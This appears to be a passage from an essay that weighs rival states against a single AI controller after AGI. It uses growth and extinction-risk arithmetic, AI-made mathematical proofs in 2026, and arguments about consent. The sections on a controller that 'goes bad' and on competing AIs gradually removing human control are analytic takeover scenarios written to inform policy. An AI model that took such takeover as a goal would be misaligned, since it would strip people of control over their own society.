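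Whichever side pulled ahead could break the deal, a weakness Fearon found in other promises between states. Forethought suggests that the two sides grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches before any breach can be decisive. OscarD, a commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum post about the paper, pointed out that two systems could also threaten or fight each other. OscarD would prefer that the two countries build one superintelligence together, but that brings back the problem of a ruler without rivals.

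### A break-even rate of growth

One can work out roughly how much growth competition would have to add to pay for its wars. The numbers here are only illustrative, because nobody knows how likely the next catastrophic war is. Suppose that each year there is a probability h of a war that halves the world's output. In the long run, such wars reduce average yearly growth by

h × ln 2 ≈ 0.69h

If h is 1 percent, a war happens about once a century, and competition has to add 0.69 percentage points to annual growth. Over a hundred years, that extra growth doubles output, which makes up for one halving. If h is 0.1 percent, competition has to add only 0.07 points.

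American incomes have grown by about 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, which is a very good record, and 0.69 points is about a third of that. The gains that Schönholzer and Weese found in Europe were smaller. Cities in the better states grew about 9 percent larger, which is less than 0.1 points a year when spread over a century. But 1 percent may be too high for h. Clauset estimates a 43 percent chance per century of another war as deadly to soldiers as the Second World War, or 0.56 percent a year. That war cut output by half or more in Germany and Japan, but not in the world as a whole.

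The formula also assumes that the loss is permanent. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* used more than a century of data from 24 countries and found that about half of the fall in consumption during a disaster later reverses. If output recovered to three-quarters of its old path, competition would need to add only 0.29 points when h is 1 percent. But the 24 countries could usually trade with others that were doing better, and a war that halved the world's output would leave few such trading partners.

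The calculation so far leaves out deaths. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. In his model, an extra yearly risk of death is worth taking only if it brings at least six times as much extra growth. Suppose the war with a 1 percent yearly probability would kill a tenth of humanity. Each person's risk of death is then 0.1 percent a year, so competition has to add another 0.6 points of growth, or about 1.3 points including the lost output. The growth needed to justify a given risk rises as people get richer, because extra goods then matter less to them than extra years of life. In one version of the model, the required ratio of growth to risk goes from six to thirteen when consumption doubles.

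### Wars that nobody survives

Growth can repair a damaged economy, but it can't reverse extinction. At a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. Whether any rate of growth could make up for this risk depends on how much good unlimited wealth would do people. Economists use γ to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume.

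Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept from AI that raised growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, or that made everyone infinitely rich at once. The same arithmetic applies to any source of growth that could kill everyone, including rivalry between armed states. This table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
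|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds the conclusions for a γ of about 1 unappealing, and much of the economic literature uses higher values. At a γ of 3, even infinite wealth isn't worth more than a 2.6 percent risk. The acceptable risk is much higher if the benefit is longer life, because people are then trading years of life for years of life. If rivalry between states brought medicine that doubled life expectancy, people could reasonably accept a risk of more than one in four. But a single controller could pay for medical research too, so only cures that would not otherwise have come count in favor of competition.

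The danger of war differs from the one in the table because it recurs every year. With γ at 2, Jones's measure of well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is a person's consumption relative to the average American's today. The average American today therefore scores 6, and the maximum is 7. Over a thousand years, a peaceful world that never grew beyond 6 would accumulate 6 × 1,000 = 6,000 units per person. Rival states that became infinitely rich on the first day but ran a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction would survive for an average of 632 of those years and accumulate 7 × 632, or about 4,420 units per person. No rate of growth could make up for the risk in this case.

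The result depends on the ceiling and the thousand-year horizon. With γ at 1, the rival states would be the better choice if their people were about 33 times as rich as today's Americans throughout. Over a single century, the rival states would last an expected 95 years, and with γ at 2 their people would need to be only 44 percent richer. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive could therefore prefer the rival states, while someone who gives distant generations equal weight would probably prefer the peace.

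### If the controller goes bad

A single controller brings a different kind of risk, a one-time chance p that it turns bad permanently. Suppose that life under a bad controller is worth no more than extinction, and that people otherwise live equally well with or without a controller. If war carries a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the controller is the better choice over a thousand years when p is below about 37 percent. If the yearly risk is 0.01 percent, p must be below about 5 percent.

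The next table gives expected well-being per person over a thousand years. γ is again 2, but living standards are no longer assumed to be equal.

| World | Expected well-being |
|---|---|
| Rival states, infinitely rich, 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 4,420 |
| Rival states, infinitely rich, 0.01% yearly risk of extinction | 6,660 |
| Controller, discovery stops, 10% chance of permanent bad rule | 5,400 |
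| Controller, discovery stops, 10% chance of 50 years of bad rule | 5,970 |
| Controller, discovery slows and people are ten times as rich as today, 10% chance of permanent bad rule | 6,210 |

Rival states go from the worst choice in the table to the best if the risk of extinction changes tenfold, and nobody can estimate that risk. Even in the worst forecasts for nuclear war, billions of people survive, so a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent assumes weapons more dangerous than today's.

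Stopping discovery does little harm in the table because the table starts everyone at the average American's consumption, which is already close to the ceiling. Someone who consumes a quarter as much has a well-being of 3, which would double if their consumption grew to the American level. A halt to growth would therefore be a disaster for most people alive now.

If discovery only slows down, those gains still come, but some people die before they do. Cancer kills around ten million people a year. If the end of competition delayed a cure by fifty years, about 500 million people would die of cancer in the meantime, nearly seven times as many as died in the Second World War. Many of them would be old and would soon have died of something else, but together they would still lose an enormous number of years of life.

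How long bad rule lasts matters more as p rises. If p were 50 percent and bad rule were permanent, the expected total without discovery would fall to 3,000, below every other entry in the table. If bad rule lasted only fifty years, the total would be 5,850. Both figures count years of bad rule as zero, which is a guess. People in most dictatorships would rather live than not, but a ruler with total control could make life worse than it is in those countries.

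If more research would lower p, waiting may be the best choice. At a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent, another ten years of rival states carries about a 1 percent chance of extinction, so waiting is worth it if it lowers p from 10 percent to below about 9 percent. Jones similarly thinks it may be best to delay AI until people can make it less dangerous.

### Discoveries without war

The historical case for competition assumes that people make the discoveries, but in 2026 AI systems began to make major ones. They did so without any war between states, although the laboratories that built them were rivals. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time any method needs to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at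 once.

According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its method on October 16 with no human input. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI announced its own proof first. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs. If either company had not existed, the world would still have had the result within days.

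Rivalry did start some of the work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers heard rumors that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous, hard math problems. On September 1 they put about 10,000 AI agents to work on the remaining ones, at a cost of millions of dollars. A week later OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had announced solutions to several closely related problems twelve hours earlier. This was the kind of emulation Hume described, and it happened without war.

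Competition has costs even in mathematics. The two announcements led to a dispute over credit, and in October two companies paid for the same discovery. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, also pointed out that competing teams don't share their insights about AI, which slows progress and makes it less safe.

*Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes how OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in a single night, solving 372 major open problems, less than a tenth of those it had given its AI. A single controller with similar systems could presumably do the same, but it's less clear that it would want to. OpenAI was competing for customers and prestige when it built these systems, and a ruler without rivals would have no such reason to spend millions on fluid equations.

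A single AI might also explore fewer ideas. Scientific American reports that two teams of researchers submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography on the same day, and both credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Two teams using the same AI may therefore add less variety than two teams did in the past. But the coincidence might only mean that the proof was easy for a good enough system to find.

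### Discovering how to live

Mathematics is the easiest subject to advance without rivals, because a computer can check a proof. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so mathematics has less need of foreign critics, who Hume thought were the toughest on a theory. Laws and customs are much harder to test. People may have to live under a school system for decades before they see its effects, and then they disagree about whether the effects are good.

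A controller could run better experiments than history provides. Schönholzer and Weese had to infer the quality of governments from population counts fifty or a hundred years apart, while a controller could try out a tax in randomly chosen towns. But it would decide what to measure, and it could never compare its own rule with someone else's. Rivals are probably more necessary for learning how to live than for learning what is true.

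The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related argument about moral views in *How to make the future better*. He thinks most people are unlikely to converge on the best ones, so a dictator probably wouldn't hold them either. He adds that a dictator would have nobody to trade with, where trade means that groups with different values each give way on what they care about less. A reader replied that competition might itself misdirect philosophical progress. That is possible, but the history of the Republic of Letters supports MacAskill, because censors in one state couldn't silence thinkers in another.

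### What competition among AIs would reward

Competition helps people only if it rewards what is good for them. Technically Exists' *Outlining the opposite of a singleton* (2018) quotes the writer Scott Alexander on contests in which some competitors give up another value to get ahead. Those who refuse die out, and the survivors end up in about the same positions as before but worse off. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of agriculture as an example of a huge change that nobody chose and that competitive pressure caused. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

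AI could bring about such a future even if every system did what its owners wanted. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how competitors might rely on these systems more and more, until humans no longer control society as a whole.

Competition among states used to help ordinary people partly because rulers needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did most of the work and the fighting, a ruler could lose people without losing much, as Mobutu could while he had copper to sell. States run by AI might then compete fiercely without having to treat people well. A single controller would need people just as little, so in either case people's welfare would depend mainly on the AIs' goals.

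Tomasik accepts that competition among countries can improve their citizens' lives and that arms races generally speed up innovation. He thinks faster innovation is good only when the innovation is beneficial and not too risky, and he doesn't think general AI qualifies. His greatest hope is that the world will unite, and he points to the United States, which needs no arms race at home because one government has a monopoly on military development. But American states fought each other from 1861 to 1865, more than seventy years after uniting under one constitution.

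*The Polarity Problem*, on the other hand, suggests that a world with several powerful AIs tends to be safer than a world with one. Both views could be right at different times. Several AIs may be safer at first and more dangerous later, after competition has had time to favor the most ruthless.

According to Assadi, a world government could in principle stop competitive pressure, but so could strong cooperation among many governments or a strong advantage for defenders. If defense were much easier than attack, a state could put its people's welfare first and survive, even if its neighbors had other priorities. This advantage might also preserve some of the discovery that a single ruler would lose.

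### Who pays and who gains

The calculations above add up gains and losses as if one person received them all. The conscripts from Bygdeå who died in Sweden's wars got nothing from the growth that came two centuries later. Even if Europe's wars did more good than harm in total, it does not follow that anyone had the right to make that trade for the conscripts. Kant held that one must never treat people merely as a means to someone else's ends, and a policy of keeping wars because they may produce better governments seems to do that.

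Forethought's case for early deals between powers includes a test that applies to this objection. A voluntary deal is good if everyone who makes it improves their own prospects and nobody else gets hurt. An agreement to box can pass this test, but hardly any war can, because conscripts rarely agree to fight and a nuclear war would cause a famine that killed people in countries that took no part in it.

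Defenders of competition can answer that nobody intends these deaths. Governments allow cars knowing that some people will die on the roads, and few think this is wrong. But most people at risk from cars also use the roads, and they can vote for lower speed limits. The people most likely to die in a war often have no influence over whether it starts.

Jones's model also gives a reason to be careful about choosing for others. With γ at 2, the average American values a year of life at 6 times their annual consumption, while someone who consumes half as much values it at 2.5 times theirs. The poorer person would accept more than twice as much danger for the same growth. A rich country that gave up competition for safety could therefore be imposing its preferences on poorer people who would rather take the risk. But if competition continued, poor people might bear the risk and see little of the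 growth.

A single AI controller also does badly on the test of consent. No proposed controller has the consent of everyone it would rule, and a permanent one would also bind people not yet born. Extinction would harm them more, if preventing people from existing can harm them. Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse, and the cutoffs in his table would be lower if the model counted it that way.
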